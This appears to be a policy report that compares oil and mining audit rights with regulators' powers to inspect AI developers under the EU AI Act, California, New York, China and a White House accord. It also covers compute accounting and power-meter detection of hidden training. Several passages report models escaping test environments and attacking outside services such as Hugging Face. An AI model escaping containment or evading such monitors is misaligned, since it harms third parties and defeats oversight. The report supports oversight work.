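The best evidence that publication changes what companies pay comes from the European and Canadian laws. These took effect at different times for different companies between 2014 and 2017, and did not apply to many of their competitors. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (Rauter, 2020) uses these differences to compare companies that had to publish with companies that did not, in the same host country, year and type of extraction.

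The payment data came from EITI reports for 13 host countries between 2010 and 2016. The more detailed tests used 769 observations, each covering one company in one country in one year. After the disclosure rules took effect, companies that had to publish their payments to host governments increased them by about 12 per cent relative to companies that did not. Payments by the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the rules caused the change.

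The study measures what companies paid, not what they owed, so it can't show how much of the increase was money they had previously avoided paying. It also provides little evidence about the effect of EITI, because all 13 countries were already publishing EITI reports. Rauter tested whether more detailed reports from the companies' home countries made a further difference.

Rauter attributes the increase in payments to companies' fear for their reputations. The increase was clearest among companies that activists had already targeted, and too small to distinguish from zero among those never targeted. It was about three times as large in the most corrupt host countries as in the rest. If this explanation is correct, the companies were responding to activists, customers and journalists, mostly outside the host country. Host governments received more money, but their officials may have learned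 nothing new about the companies' operations.

Publishing requirements also had drawbacks. Companies that had to publish reduced their new investment in host countries by 28 per cent compared with competitors that did not have to. They also bid for and won fewer oil and gas licences in Africa. Competitors took over some of the projects and increased their own spending, so host countries did not lose 28 per cent of their investment. But those competitors seem to have been less efficient. When they took over a licence, output per well fell by about 3.5 per cent compared with licences that went to companies under the rules.

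Rauter blames the uneven coverage of the rules more than publication itself. Some companies agree. In February 2020, for example, the French oil company Total asked the American regulator to apply the same rules to Total's American rivals.

### What share prices can show

Johannesen and Larsen (2016), in *The power of financial transparency*, studied how investors reacted while the European rules were going through the legislature. They examined four dates, starting with the European Parliament's first endorsement of the idea in March 2011. For each date, they compared the four-day returns of 1,978 oil, gas and mining companies listed in Europe with the returns expected without the news.

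Share prices fell significantly around two of the dates, the endorsement in 2011 and the political agreement in April 2013. Each fall was between 2.3 and 6 per cent, depending on the comparison. Investors did not clearly react to the final votes, perhaps because they already expected the rules to pass.

The lowest estimates, 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, come from comparing the companies with extractive companies listed outside Europe. This is probably the safest comparison, because a drop in oil or metal prices on the same days would affect both groups. Johannesen and Larsen point out that it could understate the effect, since investors may have expected other countries to copy Europe.

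The two economists interpret the losses as a sign that tax evasion had been profitable and that publication would make it less so. Preparing the reports cost about $0.3m per company, too little to explain the fall in share prices. But the economists acknowledge that investors may also have worried that competitors would learn something useful from the reports, and the fall is consistent with both explanations.

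In June 2021 the European Union announced a preliminary agreement to make large companies in all industries publish their taxes by country. ZEW's *EU Companies Suffer Losses in Stock Market Value* reports that affected companies lost 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of their value. Müller, Spengel and Weck (2024), in *How Do Investors Value the Publication of Tax Information*, attribute this to fears of public criticism and of revealing sensitive business information. The loss was much smaller than the one for extractive companies, as one would expect if extractive companies had more to hide, but the rules and dates differed too much to prove it.

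### Did published contracts help officials?

Since 1 January 2021, EITI countries have had to publish any extractive contract they sign or amend. EITI (2022) argues in its guidance that this helps government agencies by giving them all the same information about what a company owes. That is plausible, but the guidance is written to persuade countries to publish, and it describes a benefit they can expect rather than one that anyone has measured.

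An official looking for the terms of a contract may still not find them all. *Unfinished Business*, a review by the Natural Resource Governance Institute, reports that only 10 EITI countries have provided the required list of active contracts. Without a list, nobody can tell whether a contract is missing. Countries also often leave out amendments and annexes. Production-sharing contracts commonly put the accounting rules in an annex, so the pages most useful to a cost auditor may be missing. The EITI board has closed one gap by requiring any country that publishes an amendment to also publish the original contract or restate the terms in an updated version.

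The same omissions make it risky to compare deals. An official might see that a neighbouring country gets 60 per cent of the profit oil and demand the same, without knowing that an unpublished amendment cut the figure to 50. Even complete contracts need careful comparison, because a company will accept worse terms for a field that is cheap to develop.

Publishing a contract could help officials resist pressure when the company makes a claim about its terms. If Kenya had published Tullow's contracts, for example, lawmakers could have checked the company's claim that the contracts protected it against changes in economic terms. But a published contract is less useful when the government lacks bargaining power, as Mongolia did at Oyu Tolgoi.

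Regulators can have a contract's text and still disagree with companies about what it means. Hart Nurse found that Nigeria's petroleum regulator and the oil companies interpreted the same agreement and the same petroleum law differently, and had no process for resolving their disagreements. Okogu's team had a clearer clause, but the government had ignored it until someone did the calculation. Publishing contracts therefore probably helps most when officials already have the staff and authority to use them.

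### Deterrence and its limits

Supporters of disclosure can reply that its main benefit is deterrence, since an official who expects an accountant to trace each payment may decide not to steal one. Goldwyn compared Nigeria's audits to a doctor's check-up, which usually finds nothing but is still worth having every year. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, accepts in its study of EITI that deterrence is hard to measure, but warns against treating a lack of solid evidence for it as proof that it doesn't occur.

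U4 is more doubtful about the usual account of how disclosure works, in which citizens read the information, become dissatisfied and demand change, and the government responds. Each step depends on the one before, but people may never see the report, may be afraid to complain, or may have no way to make officials act. U4 describes the evidence on whether information changes people's behaviour as mixed and inconclusive, even when the information is about their children's schooling and health. It also notes that governments can use limited disclosure to calm justified suspicion.

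Rauter's results fit the argument for deterrence better than the Nigerian record does, but the two are compatible. A company with a public reputation may pay more as soon as it knows that campaigners can see its payments, even if the host country's tax office does nothing. A little-known company has less to fear from publicity, so an agency has to find the underpayment and collect it. According to Shaxson, the Nigerian reports were most useful to people in government and industry consultants, and there was little sign that they had helped citizens hold their rulers to account.

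Deterrence also depends on how much detail the rules require. In December 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a disclosure rule that lets companies combine many of their payments. Commissioner Lee (2020) objected that this would "obscure information crucial to anti-corruption efforts". If a company pays $80m for one project and a suspiciously low $5m for another, a combined figure of $85m hides the low one.

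EITI can suspend or exclude a country that breaks its rules, and it removed Equatorial Guinea after the government failed to comply. But exclusion also ends the reporting, and the threat has little effect on a government that never wanted to join. Angola, whose missing oil money inspired the original campaign, had not joined when Shaxson wrote.

The current EITI standard, which has applied to assessments since January 2025, deals more directly with unaudited costs. Governments are "required" to disclose how they monitor companies' costs, but only "expected" to publish their final cost and tax audits, or summaries of them (quoted in a UK EITI meeting note, 2024). Under EITI's definitions, the national committee of officials, companies and campaigners should discuss an expected disclosure and record its reasons for publishing or not. A government that withholds a cost audit, as Guyana has done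 with its third, could apparently meet this expectation by explaining why.

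## What legal powers do governments have to look inside an AI developer?

A host government's right to examine an oil company's books usually comes from the contract the company signed to get access to the deposit. AI developers generally don't sign such contracts, because they don't need a government's permission to train a model. A regulator therefore has only the powers that legislation gives it, and the laws written for advanced AI are new. The European Union's are the most detailed.

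### Documents and access under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the records that providers must draw up by law, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. Those records, listed in Annex XI, include the model's design, the origin of its training data, the compute used and, for models with systemic risk, evaluation results. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. By contrast, Kenya's oil contract with Tullow set no penalty even for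 a missing cost statement.

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the law but left both articles unchanged.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further. Officials may ask for the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the officials do, because a developer that could read their test questions might train the model to pass them.

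The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object, but the Commission makes the choice, which avoids the kind of delay Guyana has had in appointing an expert. The EU may have just as much trouble, though, finding specialists who have never worked for the industry.

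Neither article allows officials to enter a developer's offices or search its files. The Commission can do both when it investigates cartels, but for AI models it has to name what it wants and rely on the company to hand it over. The main safeguard is the fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a company with €20bn of turnover could be fined up to €600m.

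The Commission's time limit is looser than the one that defeated Kazakhstan at Kashagan. The Commission has five years from the day of an offence to impose a fine, and every request for documents or access restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. If a provider broke the rules in September 2026 and the Commission first asked about it in September 2030, it could still impose a fine until September 2035. If an offence continues, the five years begin only when it stops, so they might never begin for a developer that never files a required report. In Kenya, by contrast, the audit window could close before Tullow had delivered any figures.

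### Do the powers reach a model that nobody can buy?

Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials should hear about some models before release. What officials can do next is less clear, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued this exclusion puts a laboratory's internal tests out of the regulator's reach.

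The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties last for the model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, and described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

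Each side has a reasonable argument. A duty to assess a model's risks would be much less useful if it began only at release, after the developer had made most of the important decisions. But the power to withdraw or recall a model makes sense only if someone outside the company has the model. A court may have to decide, and until then a developer that uses its best model only internally has an argument for refusing access to it.

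### What the Commission has done so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The questions were mostly about safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

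The AI Office soon sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Constantin, who relays a report by Euronews. In July, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported that its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

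In November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). None of these steps is an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission has apparently not used its power to test a model with an employee's level of access.

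This is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for when talking is not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found supervision before August very cooperative. A regulator that is still learning can find out a lot in such conversations. Indonesia's first oil regulator was on similarly close terms with companies but lacked the expertise to challenge them.

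The AI Office has more expertise than that regulator had, but few staff. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert the office to a systemic risk. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission.

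Companies can also fail to report what the law requires. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a report on an incident in May 2026, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, groups that campaign for stricter rules argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Host governments had the same problem whenever an oil or mining company kept the only records.

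### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500m. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on its risks.

The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law gives officials no right to test the model or inspect the underlying records.

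Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers incidents that hurt people and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a break-in that injures nobody may not qualify. If a company blacks out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could at least ask for it.

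The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20bn, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, or one six-hundredth of what the EU could fine it. The penalty is probably too small to change such a company's behaviour, although a public accusation of lying about safety might change it.

New York's RAISE Act gives officials no powers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office could prove more useful than the penalties if it hires people who can understand the reports.

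### The UK and China

British officials know a good deal about advanced models, mostly because developers have agreed to show them. The government's AI Security Institute tests models that developers volunteer and has no legal power to demand them. Ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The UK does have a strong inspection power in a neighbouring field. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator can require a company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it processes personal data. The maximum fine is £17.5m or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI developer that trains on personal data could face such an inspection, but only to check its compliance with data protection law, not to find out whether a model can design a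 weapon.

Article 19 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give officials the technical support they need. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The technical standard for this assessment lists 31 risks, most of which concern the content a model generates, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

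The Chinese rules do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment. Much of the EU's law may not cover it either. But a Chinese developer would probably find it difficult to refuse a request from the authorities, whatever the rules said.

| Law | Records officials can get | Before release? | Can officials test the model? | Main penalty |
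|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and anything needed to check compliance | Disputed | Yes, with up to an employee's access | 3% of turnover or €15m; restriction or recall |
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Partly, through the summaries | No | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework and incident reports | Partly | No | $1m, then $3m |
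| China's generative AI rules | Explanations of training data and algorithms | Only for services meant for the public | Yes, in the security assessment | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

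On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The White House has since added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January.

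The companies will therefore hire their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the audits. It is also unclear which records the auditors may see, whether they may test unreleased models, and whether the government will receive their reports, all of which determine how much an audit can find.

A voluntary commitment can still be useful, because it can start sooner than a statute and a company that has publicly promised to hire auditors may be embarrassed if it doesn't. But a company can refuse to answer an auditor's questions without breaking any law, unless it has made a misleading statement to customers or investors.

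### Employees who speak up

Like Rio Tinto, AI developers have used contracts that discourage insiders from speaking out. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares in the company if they criticised it. OpenAI then released former employees from those terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects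 reports of suspected lawbreaking and so may not protect a report about a dangerous practice that is legal.

EU law protects a wider group. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors, shareholders and suppliers as well as employees. SB 53's definition would exclude Maurice Duffy, the outside coach who passed on warnings about Oyu Tolgoi, but the directive would probably cover him. The AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model to complain about its provider, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

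Most people who could give EU regulators information about an American AI lab work in the United States. If their employer dismisses them for doing so, they will usually have to bring a claim there, where a European directive may not help them.

A whistleblower can tell officials which document to ask for, which is especially valuable to a regulator with no power to search. But this information is patchy, because it depends on who is unhappy or brave enough to come forward.

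### Lawsuits as a way to get documents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

If the case goes ahead, it could reveal more than any report SB 53 requires. In American civil cases, each side can make the other produce relevant documents and can question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Investors obtained some of Rio Tinto's internal reviews this way. California's attorney general can also issue subpoenas during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit.

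The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows how far discovery can go. In 2024 OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers the company controlled, and they spent more than 150 hours doing so. That November they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work, while OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspaper had requested. A year later a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed.

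This shows that outsiders can examine training data without the developer handing over a copy. It also shows that working on the company's machines has a weakness, though the EU's rule against obstructive technical limits may reduce it.

But lawsuits are a poor substitute for inspection. They usually start after something has gone wrong, and they reach only documents that bear on the claims. Courts often order both sides to keep the material confidential, so another regulator may never see it. The company can also end the process by settling, as Rio Tinto did. And a developer that expects to be sued may write less down, or send its safety reviews through lawyers to try to keep them privileged.

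### What can a regulator threaten?

Host governments got their best results when they could stop something the company needed, such as a mine's exports. An AI regulator can impose fines and restrict the sale or use of a model, though it has no physical shipments to stop.

Treasuries and safety regulators also want different things. A treasury can settle for money without learning the truth, as Tanzania did with Acacia, but a safety regulator that closes a case without finding out what a model can do has failed, whatever the developer pays. Delay also matters more to the regulator, because by the end of a dispute as long as Guyana's, the model might be obsolete or might already have caused harm.

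Under EU rules, the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, based on an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

### Is access to the market enough?

The EU believes it does not need to own anything, because developers want to sell to Europeans. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers its law powerful enough because it threatens huge fines or bans. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

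Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a developer earns $20bn a year, a fifth of it in the EU. A ban on all its models would cost it about $11m a day:

20% × $20bn ÷ 365 = $11m

After 55 days the developer would have lost more than the maximum fine of $600m. Competitors would meanwhile be signing up its customers, some of whom would not come back. Few companies would accept that to avoid handing over evaluation results. An oil company, by contrast, can sell its crude to almost anyone, so a host government would gain no leverage by threatening not to buy it.

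A developer also has less to lose than a mining company if it leaves a country. A mining company's bargaining position weakens once it has spent billions on a mine, because the mine cannot be moved. A developer can leave a foreign market and keep its staff, models and records, which are at home. It can also hold back a product. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

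A ban would hurt Europeans too. Hospitals, banks and software firms that had built their work around a model would have to replace it quickly. Tanzania's ban on concentrate exports hurt Acacia, but it also deprived the state of royalties. Companies eventually notice when a government can't carry out a threat without doing itself too much harm. Foreign governments may also face pressure from Washington, since Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

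More basically, a market ban does not keep the danger out, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Paris whether or not anyone in France can buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another.

Market access is therefore probably enough to get documents about models on sale, and the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest it already works to some extent. It is much weaker for models a developer keeps to itself.

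Courts and police in the United States and China can directly reach the offices, computers and employees of most frontier developers. But both governments want their own companies to win, which may make them reluctant to slow one down, much as a state with mining shares may hesitate to stop production. American officials also currently have no federal law that lets them inspect a laboratory for safety. The EU has the legal right, but it has to ask for the records from abroad.

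A foreign government is in a stronger position if a developer builds a data centre on its territory. The building, chips and power supply are expensive and hard to move, so they are more like a mine than anything else a developer owns. The government could make access to records a condition of the planning permit or grid connection. This would work only if the developer could not easily do the same work in another country, and it would work best before construction, when the developer still needs the permit.

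## What would an audit right over AI training records have to contain?

A government that makes access to records a condition of a data centre permit must also specify which records it wants, who may read them and what happens if it doesn't receive them. The six companies that signed the White House accord face similar questions, since they are due to hire outside auditors by the end of this month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a form of self-regulation, so the companies and their auditors will presumably settle the details between themselves.

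The draft below starts from the audit terms in oil and mining contracts and adapts them to an AI developer. It is an inference from experience in those industries, and no regulator seems to have tried these terms together.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Records | The developer lists every large training run, with its compute logs and data sources, and every evaluation, published or not |
| Retention | It keeps these records, and a sealed copy of each model version it tests or uses, until five years after it stops using the model |
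| Audit window | Officials may start once training begins. Their time limit runs from the day they receive complete records |
| Affiliates and suppliers | Affiliates, data suppliers and cloud companies must open their records on the same terms |
| Auditor | One named authority audits. A second may step in if the first has not started within a year |
| Secrecy | Auditors may read everything but may publish only their conclusions |
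| Disputes | An expert whom both sides chose in advance decides within 60 days |
| Default | Until then, the auditor's finding decides which testing and reporting duties apply |

### Which records should a developer keep?

Cost audits usually cover one oil field or mine. A developer moves chips, data and staff between many models, so a right to audit a single model would miss a lot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors can find a company's best-known product well controlled and overlook a riskier model elsewhere in the company. The list of training runs should therefore include every run in the company above some minimum size. One candidate is 10^23 FLOP, the level above which a model can count as general-purpose according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

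An oil company gains by claiming costs it never had, so auditors start with its ledger and ask for proof of each entry. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, to leave things out, because a smaller reported total may keep a model below a legal threshold and an undisclosed test result won't raise concern. Its auditors have to look for entries that should be in the records but aren't, which is more like tracing Nigeria's stolen oil than checking ExxonMobil's invoices. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

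Evaluation results show why the list has to include everything. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. A developer that tests it once will probably record a failure. If it tests the model 100 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

A developer that published only the single attempt would mislead readers, even though the result was accurate. To prevent this, the developer could log each evaluation before it starts, recording the model version, the tools and the number of attempts. If staff then dropped a bad result, the log would show a gap.

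ExxonMobil had deleted its oldest Guyanese accounts under its own rules, so the audit clause, rather than the company, should set how long records are kept. Storage is a weak excuse for keeping less, because a model with 100bn weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The regulator can hold a hash instead of the copy itself. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Officials can later use it to confirm that the copy is exactly the one the developer sealed, which in this respect makes a model easier to preserve than a gold sample.

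Training data is harder to retain, since privacy law may require a developer to delete some of it. The audit clause could allow deletion if the developer keeps a description of what it deleted. For models released before August 2025, the Commission accepts that some information about the training data may already be lost, and asks providers to disclose and justify the gap.

### Does the model pass the threshold?

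Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its computing power to check the company's description of what it did. It is the AI counterpart of cost accounting. In both, the total has legal consequences and depends on which items are included.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's initial training. It uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate training data with an older model, and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which the new model practises tasks and software rewards good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. Without the data generation, the total is 8 × 10^24, and the legal presumption that the model carries systemic risk no longer applies.

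The European Commission (2025) published its rules for counting compute in July 2025, in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate data that is not public, even for samples the developer discarded. A developer that generated 100 samples and kept the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The rule has exceptions that would change the count in similar cases.

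| What the developer did | Compute it must count | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the generated data private | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Made the generated data public | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Kept the data private, but used 1.5 × 10^24 of the reinforcement learning compute to train a separate model that scores answers | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Kept the data private and spent another 5 × 10^24 on failed experiments | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

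The Commission leaves out generated data that is public because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. As the rule is worded, a developer could apparently bring its total below the threshold by publishing the data it had generated, though this would also give the data to its rivals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would also leave out free public resources, but it suggests that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released shortly beforehand, for example in the previous six months.

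Casper and colleagues disagree with the Commission about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the older model in the example took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, they would add this to the total, making 5.1 × 10^25. The Commission's final guidelines exclude it, though Casper and colleagues read an earlier draft as including it. They point out that the widely quoted $6m cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped teach it.

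The Commission's choice is defensible, because a teacher that large should be subject to the strict rules itself, and counting it again for every model derived from it would also subject many small models to those rules. But this assumes that the rules apply to the teacher, and they may not if the developer only uses it internally.

Casper and colleagues also propose a separate threshold for cost. If the developer in the example replaced the generated data with text from paid writers, its compute would fall below the compute threshold but its spending would rise. The proposal would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering illegal images out of the data, if the developer justifies each exemption in an itemised report that outsiders can audit. Guyana's auditors similarly asked ExxonMobil to describe each affiliate's charges.

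### Checking the total

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from the model's design or from the hardware, and an auditor can compare the two. For many language models, the design gives:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100bn weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the initial training in the example. The hardware gives:

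compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the initial training in about 14 days. If the logs show the chips were busy for 26 days, the auditor should ask what they did in the other 12. In the example, they spent those days generating data and doing reinforcement learning.

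The share of peak speed is the easiest figure to understate. If the developer reports 40 per cent instead of 50, the total for the 26 days drops from 1.1 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^24. The Commission also accepts estimates that the provider judges, as best it can, to be within 30 per cent of the true figure. A developer that honestly reported 8.5 × 10^24 might have used 1.1 × 10^25 without breaking this rule. But providers must document their assumptions, so an auditor can challenge them.

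### What a threshold leaves out

Regulators like compute thresholds for the same reasons that tax officials like reference prices. The number is available early, outsiders can partly check it, and using it exempts small companies from rules meant for large ones. Compute also tends to rise with a model's abilities.

Two models trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can pose very different risks, depending on their data, safeguards and tools. A developer can also make a model more dangerous without training it further. Brundage and colleagues give two examples, connecting the model to a new tool and relaxing a filter. Auditors can therefore use compute to decide which developers to examine, but not to determine what their models can do.

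Thresholds also go out of date. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a developer whose largest run just reached the threshold one year would be at 16 to 25 times the threshold two years later. Distillation and better methods may also let others produce capable models below it. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulators to revise thresholds regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk on other grounds.

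### Is there an independent meter?

All of these calculations rely on the developer's own logs. An oil auditor can at least check a company's figures against a meter at the export terminal, and several groups are looking for an AI equivalent.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already have records of their customers' use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate each customer's total use, which sets an upper limit on any single job. If a developer rented enough chips for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and had no others, it could not have used more than that on one model. But officials would need figures from every cloud company the developer used. The method also works badly for a developer such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres and so keeps the usage records itself.

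A public register of chips would be feasible soon, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it would set only a loose limit on how much computation a developer could have done. Running at full speed for a year, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to train 28 models like the one in the example. A counter on each chip would be the closest thing to an oil meter, but the same paper cites an assessment that found no working prototypes.

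Electricity may be more promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions does not produce one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether an outside power meter could detect this rhythm. When the operator hid nothing, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise raised the compute needed by 93 to 267 per cent. They have not tested the method at a real data centre, and other work with a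 similar rhythm would trigger false alarms.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested only one real chip, with a very small model. He recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work, then used software to flag any current that differed from the recording. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The weak point is the original recording, because if the operator trains a model while the inspector is making it, the software can miss later training without any sign of trouble.

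Even a perfect power meter would show only when a developer was training a model, not what the model learned. It would mainly help auditors find training runs that the developer had left off its list.

### Suppliers and deadlines

Kenya's contract covered the contractor's own books but left unclear whether the government could audit its affiliates' books. An AI clause that covered only the developer would leave a bigger gap, because a different company may supply the chips, the data or both. A statute can bind those suppliers directly. If the audit right comes from a permit or a contract, the developer would have to include it in its contracts with suppliers.

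Companies could also divide up the training. Casper and colleagues would treat firms in a formal partnership as one developer, but unrelated firms are harder to deal with. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Three companies could each add 3 × 10^24 FLOP in turn, nearly doubling the model's total compute, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

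If the time limit started only when complete records arrived, governments would not lose their audit window as Kenya did. But officials also need to start early, because a late audit can't undo harm already done. Gomez and colleagues note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a four-month audit that began at release would end after the next model came out.

### How deep should an audit go?

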